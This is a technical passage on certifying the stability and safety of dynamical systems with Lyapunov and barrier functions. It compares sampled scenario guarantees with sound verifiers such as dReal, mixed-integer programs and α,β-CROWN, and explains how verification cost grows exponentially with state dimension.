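Suppose a certificate has met ε = 10⁻⁴ with samples drawn uniformly from an n-dimensional unit cube. Its violating set then has a volume of at most 10⁻⁴, with the stated confidence. If that set is itself a cube, its side can be up to ε^(1/n), so it can span 1% of each variable's range for n = 2, 40% for n = 10 and 63% for n = 20. The probability of a violation is still small in twenty dimensions because a random state lands in the cube only if all twenty coordinates fall within their 63% at once, and 0.63²⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁴.

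"A small region" therefore means one with a small share of the volume, and above a few dimensions such a region can still be wide. To limit a cube of undetected failures to 1% of each axis when n = 10, ε would have to be 10⁻²⁰, which requires about 10²¹ samples without a failure.

The effect is even stronger for a ball. The largest ball inside the unit cube touches every face, but its volume falls from 0.79 for n = 2 to 0.0025 for n = 10 and 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ for n = 20. A certificate for a twenty-variable system could therefore fail at every state within 0.5 of the centre and still have a violation probability below 10⁻⁷. If the centre is the equilibrium, these failures cover the states where a stable system spends most of its time.

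The same thing happens to starting sets. *Data-driven certificate synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2026), the journal version of their paper on neural certificates, includes an eight-variable example in which each coordinate ranges from −2.2 to 2.2 and starts between 0.9 and 1.1. The starting set takes up about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the domain. If the samples came uniformly from the domain, a certificate could break the starting condition at every starting state and almost certainly pass. Rickard and colleagues avoid this by checking that condition at points inside the starting set.

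The violating set could also be a corridor that runs straight from one face of the cube to the opposite face. A corridor with a volume of 10⁻⁴ has a width along each of the other axes of 0.0001 for n = 2, 0.36 for n = 10 and 0.62 for n = 20. This shape matters most for a barrier certificate, because a trajectory can reach the unsafe set only if B rises along it, and in a corridor B can keep rising along many neighbouring trajectories until they reach that set.

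The failure set could also be a thin shell, which uniform samples are more likely to hit as n grows. The function ½x² failed on the outer 1% of the interval |x| ≤ 1.01. The same system in n variables is ẋ = −x(1 − |x|²), where |x| is the distance from the origin, and V = ½|x|² fails on the shell between distance 1 and 1.01. This shell makes up 1% of the ball |x| ≤ 1.01 for n = 1, 9.5% for n = 10 and 18% for n = 20. One hundred uniform samples all miss it with probability 37% for n = 1, but only about 1 in 21,000 for n = 10. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface, so uniform samples rarely test the middle.

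The set could also consist of many small, separate cubes. For n = 10, a million cubes with sides of 0.1 have a total volume of 10⁻⁴. A trajectory that passes through one of them may still be safe, since B can later fall by more than it rose. The value of ε is the same for the single cube, the corridor, the shell and the scattered cubes, so distinguishing them requires knowledge of the dynamics or a different kind of check.

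### From almost all states to all states

A sampled guarantee can extend to every state if the quantities in the certificate's inequalities cannot change too quickly between nearby states. Each inequality can be written as "something ≤ 0". Let g(x) be the largest left-hand side at x, so that the certificate holds at x when g(x) ≤ 0. We assume that g has a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that moving a distance r changes g by at most Lr. We also require a margin γ > 0 at every sample xᵢ, so that g(xᵢ) ≤ −γ.

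The usual theorem, applied to the tightened inequality, gives a bound ε on the probability of the states where g(x) > −γ. Take any state x and a ball of radius r around it. If the ball has a probability greater than ε, it cannot consist entirely of such states. It must contain some y with g(y) ≤ −γ, and since y is within r of x,

g(x) ≤ g(y) + Lr ≤ −γ + Lr.

This is at most zero when r ≤ γ/L. So if every ball of radius γ/L has probability greater than ε, the certificate holds everywhere.

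The remaining step is to find the probability of a ball. A ball of radius r in n dimensions has the volume vₙrⁿ, where vₙ = π^(n/2)/Γ(n/2+1) and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. Under uniform sampling of a unit cube, the worst case is a ball centred on a corner, because only a fraction 1/2ⁿ of it lies inside. Its probability is vₙ(r/2)ⁿ. Setting this equal to ε gives

r = 2(ε/vₙ)^(1/n).

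Every state is guaranteed to lie within r of one where the tightened inequality holds, but r shrinks only as ε^(1/n). Since N is proportional to 1/ε, halving r takes 2ⁿ times as many samples.

Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2015) proved the general theorem in *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach*. It bounds the gap between the optimum of a sampled convex program and the optimum of the program that imposes the constraint at every point. Salamati and colleagues apply it to barrier certificates. Their program minimises a number K that loosens all the inequalities equally, so a negative optimum means that every sampled inequality holds with a margin. If K + L·r(ε) ≤ 0, the barrier is valid at every state with the stated confidence. They note that the number of uniform samples needed grows as the n-th power of L.

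With γ/L = 0.1, every state must be within a tenth of the cube's side of a good one. For this ratio, the table gives the number of random samples for a finished certificate at β = 10⁻⁶. The last column is for a regular grid with spacing 2r/√n along each axis. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Mulagaleti and Del Prete, 2025) gives this spacing as sufficient to put every state within r of a grid point.

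| n | Required ε | Random samples | Grid points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.9 × 10⁻³ | 1,760 | 64 |
| 4 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 448,000 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 171 million | 4.8 million |
| 10 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 5.5 × 10¹³ | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| 20 | 2.5 × 10⁻²⁸ | 5.6 × 10²⁸ | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |

The grid needs 27 to 50 times fewer points and has no β, because its points are certain to cover the cube. Random sampling therefore has no advantage here unless the engineer cannot choose the states, as with recorded data. The number of points grows exponentially with n however they are arranged. N balls of radius r can cover the unit cube only if their total volume is at least 1, so N must be at least 1/(vₙrⁿ). For r = 0.1 and n = 20, this is about 4 × 10²¹.

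A ratio of 0.1 is also generous. Mulagaleti and Del Prete trained a small network as a barrier for a system with two state variables. With their constants, every state near the boundary of the safe set has to lie within about 0.0034 of a checked state. Checking the whole set at that density takes 2,788,210 samples. They cut this about tenfold, to 273,676, by dividing the set into 32 layers according to the value of the barrier. Deep inside the safe set, the barrier can rise a little without the system leaving the set, so the inner layers need fewer samples. The exponent is still n, though, and they leave the exponential growth of their sample bound as a problem for future work.

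All of these counts require a value for L. An estimate based on the steepest slope between pairs of sampled states can be too low but never too high, and if it is too low, the guarantee for all states no longer follows.

### A comparison on the same systems

In 2023, Nejati and colleagues published a method that gives a guarantee for all states of a deterministic system. It samples states, records the state that follows each one, and uses these pairs to fit a barrier with a margin as described above. Rickard and colleagues, who compared it with their own method on several systems, describe its sample requirements as linear in d and exponential in the dimension of the space the samples come from.

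Rickard and colleagues report that, on a model of an electric motor with two state variables, the method of Nejati and colleagues used 257,149 pairs and took 307 seconds. The resulting barrier shows, with a confidence of 0.99, that every trajectory is safe. The method of Rickard and colleagues used 1,000 trajectories and took 1.4 seconds, but at the same confidence it shows only that the next trajectory is unsafe with a probability of at most 1%.

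The difference in sample counts overstates the difference in data, because a trajectory contains many pairs. With 100 steps each, as in another of their examples, 1,000 trajectories contain 100,000 pairs. For a two-variable system in a simulator, saving five minutes is little reason to accept a 1% risk. The same judgement applies to a jet engine model, also with two variables. For that model, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, report 5,123 seconds for the guarantee covering every trajectory and 367 seconds for a violation level of 1.5%.

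For a nonlinear system with four variables, Rickard and colleagues calculate that the method of Nejati and colleagues would need at least 10¹⁹ samples, and even then could guarantee a confidence of at most 10⁻³⁰. A useful confidence is close to 1, so this is effectively no guarantee. Rickard and colleagues obtained ε = 0.020 at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁵ from 1,000 trajectories of a discrete-time version of the system.

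The two extra variables explain only part of the 10¹⁹ figure. Squaring the motor's 257,149 gives about 7 × 10¹⁰, so most of the increase must come from a larger L or a smaller margin relative to the domain. A likely contributor is a term in the dynamics proportional to √|x₁|, whose slope is unbounded near x₁ = 0. If the domain includes x₁ = 0, no finite Lipschitz constant exists in general, and the calculation used an estimated one. A smoother four-variable system could need far fewer samples, as the 448,000 in the table suggests.

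A guarantee for all states is also impossible when some trajectories are unsafe. Rickard and colleagues enlarged the unsafe set of a two-variable system until about 1.1% of its trajectories entered it. Their method still returned a certificate, with ε = 0.388. The bound is loose because training had to discard many trajectories.

Their results also show that ε depends little on n when the number of samples is fixed. With 1,000 trajectories and β = 10⁻⁵, a two-variable system took over two hours and ended with ε = 0.052, while the eight-variable system took a quarter of a second and ended with ε = 0.019. Rickard and colleagues attribute the difference to the two-variable system being harder. Its trajectories move towards the unsafe set before turning away, while the starting and unsafe sets of the eight-variable system are probably easy to separate.

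"Dimension-free" accurately describes the number of samples needed for a given ε once d or the compression set is fixed. It does not describe how d grows with the system, how wide a region of failures can be, or what a guarantee for every state requires. In this comparison, the system with the smaller ε can have the wider region of failures. If the starting states are uniform in their box, violating states can fill a smaller box with sides 23% as long in the two-variable system, where ε = 0.052, and 61% as long in the eight-variable system, where ε = 0.019.

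## How sound verification works and why its cost grows

A sound verifier checks whole regions of states directly, rather than checking single states and using a Lipschitz constant to extend each result to a ball. It computes bounds on the certificate that hold at every state in a region. If the bounds satisfy the inequalities, the region is verified. If they are too loose, the verifier splits the problem and tries again. SMT solvers, mixed-integer programs and bound propagation differ in how they compute the bounds and in what they split.

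### A network with two units

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(y) = max(0, y). Take the network

B(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1

and suppose that B has to be positive for every x from −1 to 1, because this interval is the unsafe set. A sketch shows that it is. B equals 0.1 up to x = 0, climbs to 0.6 at x = 0.5 and stays there. Nobody can sketch a network with thousands of units and several inputs, so a verifier has to reach the same conclusion from bounds.

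The crudest bounds come from interval arithmetic, which tracks only the range of each quantity. On this interval the first unit's output is between 0 and 1 and the second's is between 0 and 0.5, so B is at least 0 − 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4, which doesn't determine the sign of B. The bound is loose because it combines the smallest output of the first unit with the largest output of the second, and no single x produces both.

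### Searching for a counterexample with an SMT solver

For this network, an SMT solver has to decide whether any x between −1 and 1 has B(x) ≤ 0, which means

ReLU(x) ≤ ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.1.

dReal, which Gao, Kong and Clarke introduced in 2013, accepts formulas with tanh, sine and other nonlinear functions. It starts from a box, meaning a range for every variable, and prunes the box by running interval arithmetic forwards and backwards through the formula. Here the second unit outputs at most 0.5, so the inequality forces ReLU(x) ≤ 0.4 and therefore x ≤ 0.4. For those x the second unit outputs 0, and the inequality becomes ReLU(x) ≤ −0.1, which is impossible. The box is empty, so no counterexample exists and B is positive on the whole interval.

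For larger networks, pruning alone is rarely enough. When pruning stalls, dReal cuts the box in half along one variable and prunes each half, and it repeats this until every box is empty or some surviving box is very small. If every box is empty, dReal returns "unsatisfiable", which means that the original formula has no solution. If a very small box survives, it returns "δ-satisfiable", which means that the formula has a solution once every inequality in it is loosened by δ, a tolerance that the user sets. For example, suppose we replace the constant 0.1 in B by 0.0005 and set δ = 0.001. B is still positive everywhere, but B(x) ≤ 0.001 has solutions, so dReal may return either answer.

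The tolerance δ matters most near an equilibrium. For V = ½x² and ẋ = −x + x³, the derivative V̇ = −x²(1 − x²) is above −0.001 whenever |x| is below about 0.032. With δ = 0.001, a proof is not guaranteed unless the search excludes at least that interval. Chang and colleagues similarly exclude a small ball around the equilibrium.

The −0.4 above illustrates why dReal is slow on networks. Interval arithmetic treats quantities that depend on the same x as if they could vary independently. When a unit adds up 64 outputs from the previous layer, its computed range is as wide as all 64 ranges added together, and the next layer's ranges are computed from that.

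### One binary variable per undecided unit

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and a mixed-integer program can describe it exactly. Such a program is a linear program in which some variables may take only the values 0 and 1. Let y be the input of a unit, z its output, and l and u the lowest and highest values that y can take. If l ≥ 0, then z = y, and if u ≤ 0, then z = 0. Only a unit with l < 0 < u is undecided, and it needs a binary variable a with

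z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ y − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces z = y, and setting a = 0 forces z = 0. The solver then minimises the network's output over all states and all binary variables, and a positive minimum proves the condition.

Solvers first let each a be any number between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. For the two-unit network, its minimum is −0.15, at x = 0. This is a valid lower bound because the relaxed program allows every solution that the exact one does, but it is negative, so the solver branches on the first unit's variable. With a = 0, x lies between −1 and 0, the second unit is off and B = 0.1. With a = 1, x lies between 0 and 1, and once the solver recomputes the second unit's range, the minimum is again 0.1. Both branches have a positive minimum, so the proof is complete.

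With k undecided units there are 2^k combinations of on and off, although most are usually impossible. In our example both units are undecided, but no x can turn the first off and the second on. A single layer of 64 units has 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, combinations. States in n dimensions can produce at most C(64,0) + C(64,1) + … + C(64,n) of them, because each unit switches on one side of a hyperplane and 64 hyperplanes divide n-dimensional space into at most that many pieces. This bound is 2,081 for n = 2 and about 1.8 × 10¹¹ for n = 10, so a small state dimension limits the count, but the limit weakens as the dimension grows.

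A better algorithm is unlikely to avoid this growth in every case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017, in the paper that introduced the Reluplex solver, that deciding whether a ReLU network can produce a given kind of output on a given set of inputs is NP-complete. A short construction shows that the problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of finding true or false values for variables so that every clause of three literals contains a true one. The network has one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable, and its output is a sum of two kinds of terms. Each variable contributes ½ − |xᵢ − ½|, which two ReLU units can compute and which is zero only if xᵢ is 0 or 1. Each clause contributes ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of its three literals and a negated variable counts as 1 − xᵢ. No term is negative, so the output is zero exactly when the inputs form a solution.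 An algorithm that could always decide quickly whether the output stays positive could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

The exact encoding also requires everything else in the inequality to be piecewise linear, which rules out a sine in the dynamics. A benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) avoids the sine by using a shallow ReLU network trained to imitate the dynamics of a four-rotor drone moving in a vertical plane. A proof on that benchmark applies to the learned dynamics, and extending it to the original equations would require a bound on the difference between the two.

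### Carrying straight lines through the network

Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. It encloses each nonlinear unit between two straight lines and combines the lines into a bound on the whole network. The most widely used tool in this family for control problems is α,β-CROWN, and Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how it works. For an undecided ReLU unit the lines are

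αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any slope from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph.

The calculation runs backwards from the output. At each layer it replaces a unit by its lower line if the unit enters with a positive coefficient, and by its upper line if the coefficient is negative. In our network the first unit has a positive coefficient, so we use αx. The second has a negative one, and its input x − 0.5 ranges from −1.5 to 0.5, so its upper line is 0.25(x + 1). This gives

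B(x) ≥ αx − 0.25(x + 1) + 0.1.

With α = 0.25 the x terms cancel and the bound is −0.15, as in the relaxed linear program. They can cancel because x is kept as a symbol until the end. With α = 0 the bound is −0.4, no better than interval arithmetic, and with α = 1 it is −0.9. The α in the tool's name refers to its search for good slopes.

The bound is still negative, so the verifier splits the interval at 0. On the left half, both units output 0, so B = 0.1. On the right half, the first unit equals x. The second unit's input runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and its upper line is 0.5x, so B ≥ x − 0.5x + 0.1 ≥ 0.1. The bound is now positive on both halves, which completes the proof. Branch and bound repeats this step wherever the bounds are inconclusive.

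One backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, and a graphics processor can run it on tens of thousands of cells at once. The tool usually searches for a counterexample first, by projected gradient descent. If it finds none, it tries one pass without splitting, and it starts to split only if that pass is inconclusive. It can cut the longest side of a cell, but it is usually better to cut the side along which the linear bound varies most. The variation along side i is |aᵢ| times the side's length, where aᵢ is the coefficient of xᵢ in the bound.

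A Lyapunov function needs to decrease only inside one of its own level sets, but the tool accepts only boxes. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues therefore rewrite the condition to require that at every x in a surrounding box, either V is decreasing, or V(x) > c₂, or V(x) < c₁. This means V has to decrease only where c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂. A cell passes once the bounds prove that any one of the three alternatives holds throughout it.

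### Gradients and products

The derivative condition ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 makes verification harder because it requires bounds on the network's gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of one matrix per layer, and each matrix contains the slopes of that layer's units at the current state. A tanh unit has slope 1 − tanh²(y), a bell-shaped function that needs its own pair of bounding lines. The slopes of different layers then multiply each other, and the resulting gradient multiplies the dynamics f(x).

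A straight line cannot follow a product of two varying quantities. The usual remedy is a McCormick relaxation. If p is at least l_p and q is at least l_q, then (p − l_p)(q − l_q) ≥ 0, and multiplying this out gives

pq ≥ l_q·p + l_p·q − l_p·l_q.

The right-hand side is linear in p and q. The error is the product (p − l_p)(q − l_q), which is at most the width of p's range times the width of q's, so halving both ranges cuts the largest error to a quarter. A system with n state variables has n such products between ∇V and f, in addition to those between layers. A discrete-time certificate avoids them because its condition compares V at two successive states and contains no gradient.

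Several groups have built gradient bounds into verifiers. *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines gradient bounds for ReLU networks with linear bounds on the dynamics. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) covers tanh, sigmoid and other activations by applying McCormick relaxations between layers and to the product of the gradient and the dynamics. In *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that such relaxations are still too conservative, and use the analytical properties of the activation functions to tighten the gradient bounds.

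With ReLU, bounds can also be too loose on an interval where the network's slope changes, as the two-unit network shows. Suppose we want to check that B never rises between −1 and 1, again for the system ẋ = −x + x³. The slope of B is 0 below x = 0, 1 between 0 and 0.5, and 0 above that. On the whole interval, the bounds put the slope between −1 and 1 and f between −0.385 and 0.385. This gives only Ḃ ≤ 0.385, which is too weak to prove that B never rises. If we split the interval at 0 and 0.5, the slope is constant on each piece. On the middle piece x³ ≤ 0.25x, so Ḃ = −x + x³ ≤ −0.75x ≤ 0, and on the other two pieces Ḃ = 0.

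Those cuts worked because one happened to fall at x = 0. In a cell with x = 0 in its interior, the slope can be anywhere from 0 to 1 and the velocity changes sign, so the upper bound on Ḃ stays above zero however narrow the cell is. Cells around x = 0.5 avoid this problem because the velocity is negative on both sides and either slope satisfies the condition. For a ReLU certificate, the verifier must therefore cut along the kink or rely on the condition holding for the slopes on both sides of it.

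### Counting the cells

Suppose the verifier divides a unit cube domain into cells of side h, and let m be the smallest margin by which the inequality holds anywhere in the domain. The proof succeeds if the error of the bounds is less than m on every cell.

With interval arithmetic the error is proportional to the width of the cell, say c·h, because the range of a function over a cell grows with its slope. The error equals m when h = m/c, and the cube then contains

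(1/h)^n = (c/m)^n

cells. This is the growth of the Lipschitz grid from the previous section, with regions in place of points.

Linear bounds follow the slope of a smooth function and miss only its curvature. In one variable, a function whose second derivative never exceeds M in size differs from the straight line between its end points by at most Mh²/8. The error is c·h², where c now measures curvature, and it equals m when h = √(m/c). The number of cells is

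(c/m)^(n/2).

The table gives both counts for c/m = 100.

| State dimension n | Cells, error proportional to h | Cells, error proportional to h² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 10,000 |
| 6 | 10¹² | 10⁶ |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 10¹² |

Linear bounds halve the exponent, so the same number of cells can handle twice as many dimensions, but the number of cells needed still grows exponentially with dimension. In practice, c also rises with n and with the depth of the network, because the derivative condition sums n products and each layer adds error.

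The estimate is accurate when the margin is about equally small everywhere and every variable enters the inequality nonlinearly. Real certificates often don't meet these conditions. A verifier that splits only inconclusive cells leaves large cells wherever the margin is large. If the margin is smallest on one surface and grows steadily with distance from it, the exponents fall to about n − 1 for intervals and n/2 − 1 for linear bounds (for n above 2). Linear bounds also reproduce exactly any variable that enters the inequality only linearly, so their exponent counts only the remaining variables.

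The margin shrinks to zero at an equilibrium, so cells must be smaller near it, but their total number grows slowly as the excluded ball around the equilibrium shrinks. For a Lyapunov function like ½|x|², the margin at distance r from the equilibrium is proportional to r², and the interval error on a cell of side h is proportional to r·h. It is therefore enough to make the side of each cell a small fixed fraction of r, and each shell between r and 2r then needs the same number of cells. Halving the radius of the excluded ball adds one shell. The number of cells per shell still grows exponentially with the state dimension n.

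### Thousands of inputs and a tiny region

Verifiers have proved statements about image classifiers despite their many inputs, because each statement covers only a small region. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. The statement is typically that the label of one particular photograph cannot change if each pixel value moves by at most, say, 2/255 of its range. This region is a cube with a side of about 0.016, narrow enough that the error of the linear bounds is often smaller than the classifier's margin. The verifier then needs only one cell, so n hardly matters.

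If one cell is not enough, splitting the inputs is impractical, because cutting each of the 3,072 axes once produces 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, cells. Verifiers for image classifiers split on undecided units instead, and the β part of α,β-CROWN makes this efficient.

The amount of computation depends on the width of the region being verified as well as the number of inputs, n. The width relative to m/c determines how many pieces each axis must be cut into, and that number is raised to the power n. If each axis needs only one piece, increasing n makes no difference. The region around one photograph takes up about 10⁻⁵⁵⁰⁰ of the space of possible images, whereas a safety certificate has to hold over its entire domain.

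### The same networks with dReal and with bound propagation

Vertovec and colleagues ran both kinds of verifier on identical networks. Their certificates are control barrier functions, which require only that at every state some allowed input keeps the system safe, instead of fixing the controller in advance. Their sign convention is the reverse of the one above, so B is non-negative on the certified set and the condition is

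∇B(x)·f(x) + max over u of ∇B(x)·g(x)u + αB(x) ≥ 0,

where g(x)u is the effect of the input u and α is a positive constant, which they set to 1. All the networks use tanh.

The cells are simplices, the n-dimensional version of triangles. On each one, the method computes linear bounds on B, on its gradient and on the dynamics, and combines them into a single linear inequality. It accepts the cell if the bounds prove the condition and rejects the whole certificate if they prove a violation. Otherwise it splits the simplex in half at the midpoint of its longest edge. The computer that ran the method had a 2016 consumer graphics card with 6 GB of memory.

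| System | n | Units per hidden layer | Cells examined | Bound propagation | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 2 | 2 | 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 s | 635 s |
| Barrier 3 | 2 | 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 s | 1,820 s |
| Barrier 4 | 3 | 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 s | timeout |
| Darboux | 2 | 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timeout |
| 2D-Control | 2 | 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 s | no result given |
| Cart-Pole | 4 | 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | no result given |

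Barrier 4 models an aircraft that has to avoid an obstacle, and Cart-Pole models a cart balancing a pole. The last two rows are the systems with control inputs, and Vertovec and colleagues list no dReal times for them. Bound propagation certified the whole domain in all six cases. In the two cases where both tools finished, it was 383 and 312 times faster than dReal.

Dividing the times by the cell counts separates the effect of the network from the effect of the state dimension. For the networks with two layers of 64 units, each cell took between 0.7 and 1.6 milliseconds in two, three and four dimensions. The Darboux network has about 15 times as many parameters as the two-dimensional networks with those layers, and took about 16 milliseconds per cell. The time per cell therefore grows roughly in proportion to the size of the network. With the same layer sizes, increasing the state dimension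 raised the number of cells from a few thousand in two dimensions to 25,446 in three and 3 million in four.

Six systems with different dynamics cannot establish a growth rate, and the step from three to four dimensions also adds a control input and harder equations. The direction of the trend still agrees with the derivation. The location of the cells does too, since Vertovec and colleagues found that the mesh was finest where B or the derivative condition was close to zero and stayed coarse elsewhere.

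Verifying the 10¹² cells listed in the table for twelve dimensions would take 22 years at the Cart-Pole rate of about 1,400 cells per second. Better hardware reduces this time by a constant factor. With c/m = 100 and linear bounds, a verifier that is 10,000 times faster can handle four more dimensions in the same time.

### How far proofs reached in 2025 and 2026

In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained controllers together with Lyapunov functions and extended α,β-CROWN to check the continuous-time condition. On six benchmarks with two state variables, their verifier took 3.0 to 3.9 seconds, while dReal took from 114 seconds to nearly 11 hours. Their verifier was 30 to 10,000 times faster, depending on the benchmark.

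Part of the gain comes from adjusting the band between c₁ and c₂ during the search, as Li and colleagues do. Earlier work found the widest provable band by bisection, which reruns the whole verification for each trial value. In the newer method, if the verifier finds a counterexample near the edge of the band, the band shrinks to exclude it. Cells that have already passed stay valid because the new condition is weaker.

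With four variables, verification took much longer. The cart-pole proof took 76,443 seconds, or about 21 hours, and dReal returned no answer. Vertovec and colleagues certified their cart-pole 36 times faster, but their certificate only had to keep the cart's position within limits, because the domain already limited the pole's angle to within 30 degrees. Li and colleagues had to show that V falls throughout a large region of attraction. The two runs also used different networks and machines, so running time is hard to predict from n = 4 alone.

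The largest system for which Li and colleagues completed a formal proof was the quadrotor in a vertical plane, which has six state variables. The proof took more than 58 hours (209,504 seconds) and covers less than their others. It shows that V decreases wherever its value is between 0.2 and 0.20001, and that no trajectory escapes through the edge of the domain. A trajectory that starts with V ≤ 0.2 therefore stays there forever, but the proof does not establish that the drone settles at its target, since V might stop decreasing somewhere inside the set. The proof was feasible because the band is so thin that V is well below or well above it in almost every cell, and those cells pass without any check of the derivative.

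Li and colleagues relied on projected gradient descent to check the full condition on this system and on two others with six variables, and it found no violations. For a quadrotor in three dimensions, with twelve state variables, longer searches often found states that violated the certificate's inequality. More than a million simulated trajectories all converged, which is good evidence about the controller but not evidence for the certificate.

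Verification can go beyond six variables. Peruffo and colleagues' solver handled linear barriers in eight, and the discrete-time condition is easier to bound than the continuous-time one. For neural Lyapunov functions in continuous time, though, Li and colleagues identify loose bounds on the product of gradient and dynamics as the main obstacle to higher dimensions. A run that reaches its time limit still produces lists of proved and undecided cells, and engineers can sample the undecided ones.

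### Training for an easier proof

The cell count depends on c/m, and training can change both c and m. A certificate with low curvature and a wide margin needs fewer cells than one with high curvature that barely satisfies the same inequalities.

The usual loop of training on counterexamples stops as soon as no more violations appear, which tends to leave a thin margin. It also needs a good starting point. Li and colleagues tested reduced versions of their training method on the cart-pole. When they skipped the first stage, which shapes V over the region of attraction, or drew the training states at random, no run produced a certificate that passed any check. With the first stage alone, every run passed the trajectory test but none passed formal verification. With both stages, every run passed formal verification. Random states failed partly because the region of attraction filled less than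 1% of the training domain, so nearly all the draws landed outside it.

Certified training uses the verifier's bounds as the training objective. Bound propagation computes a lower bound using matrix multiplications and simple formulas, so the bound has a gradient with respect to the network's weights. Let F(x) > 0 be the condition to prove. The algorithm divides the domain into boxes, computes a lower bound on F over each box, and adds up the amounts by which these bounds fall below zero. Gradient descent then changes the weights to reduce the total. If the bound on a box does not rise above zero, the algorithm cuts the box in two and continues with the halves. Once the lower bound is above zero on every box, the bounds prove the condition for the trained network, provided the software is correct and controls its rounding errors.

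Wang, Knoedler and colleagues likewise put branch and bound inside the training loop in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, and Kong and colleagues also train certificates with bounds. According to Li and colleagues' tutorial, a certified-trained model for the six-variable quadrotor was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. If the cell count follows (c/m)^(n/2) with n = 6, a fivefold speedup corresponds to a c/m about 40% lower. The same reduction in c/m would make verification about 25 times faster in twelve dimensions. Training for verifiability therefore helps more as n grows, but the remaining verification time grows faster than the speedup.

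Certified training restricts the choice of certificate. A function may satisfy every inequality and still be hard to bound, so training favors functions whose bounds are tight enough to verify, possibly with a smaller certified region.

### Proving the parts separately

Some large systems consist of many small ones, and then the exponent need not be the total dimension. Consider a platoon of ten vehicles, each with two state variables and each reacting only to the one in front. The whole platoon has n = 20. Give vehicle i its own certificate Vᵢ, which depends only on that vehicle's state, and suppose that

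V̇ᵢ ≤ −aVᵢ + bVᵢ₋₁, with 0 ≤ b < a,

where the last term is absent for the leader. Let W be the largest of the ten values at any moment. For the vehicle that attains it, Vᵢ₋₁ is at most W, so its certificate falls at a rate of at least (a − b)W. Hence W falls towards zero and the entire platoon settles.

Each inequality involves one vehicle and its predecessor, so it has four variables. With c/m = 100 and linear bounds, a single proof for the whole platoon would need 10²⁰ cells, while ten separate proofs would need 10,000 cells each. If the vehicles are identical, one proof for a following vehicle and a smaller one for the leader are enough, and both remain valid for a platoon of a hundred vehicles.

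*Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) develops this kind of reuse for neural certificates. It gives conditions under which a verified network stays verified when a new subsystem is added, provided the subsystem has been checked separately with its couplings taken into account. It also gives an algorithm that reduces a large system to the smallest network that still needs verification. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, allow the set of neighbours to change with the state, as when robots move past each other. They transfer controllers and certificates between systems with the same structure, and test the method on robot groups and vehicle platoons.

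The condition b < a requires each part to be stable enough by itself to withstand the influence of its neighbours, so a system that is stable only because its parts compensate for one another may have no certificates of this form. Compositional proofs help little with a single quadrotor, because its position, tilt and rotation affect each other too strongly to separate. They extend sound verification to systems with many variables and weak connections between parts, but the computation for each tightly coupled part still grows exponentially with its dimension.

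## What each guarantee says and what it assumes

Engineers may call a controller "certified" after either kind of check, so it helps to write out both statements in full.

| Sound proof | Sampled guarantee |
|---|---|
| For every state x in the domain X of the model ẋ = f(x), the certificate's inequalities hold. | With probability at least 1−β over the draw of N independent states from the distribution P, the method returns a certificate whose inequalities fail at a new state from P with probability at most ε. |

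In symbols, the sampled guarantee is

Pᴺ{ P{x : the inequalities fail at x} ≤ ε } ≥ 1−β,

where P is the probability for a single state and Pᴺ the probability for the whole set of samples.

If there are bad states, the sampled statement gives no information about where they are.

### Independent draws

The formula (1−ε)^N ≤ β multiplies N probabilities, which is valid only for independent samples. Successive states of one trajectory are not independent, because each determines the next. *A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verify Safety-Critical Systems* (Akella and Ames, 2022) illustrates how much this matters with the Robotarium, a laboratory where small wheeled robots share an arena and a filter on their commands is meant to prevent collisions. The barrier h is the smallest distance between any two robots minus a required distance, so here a positive value means safe.

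Akella and Ames drew 100 random combinations of starting positions and goals for three robots and simulated each for 100 steps of 0.03 seconds. They treated the 10,000 transitions as 10,000 samples and used a one-variable scenario program to find the largest γ such that h after every transition was at least γ times |h| before it. This γ was 0.953, and any γ of zero or more means that h never became negative. With N = 10,000 and β = 10⁻⁶, they concluded that a random run has at most a 0.0014 probability of being unsafe.

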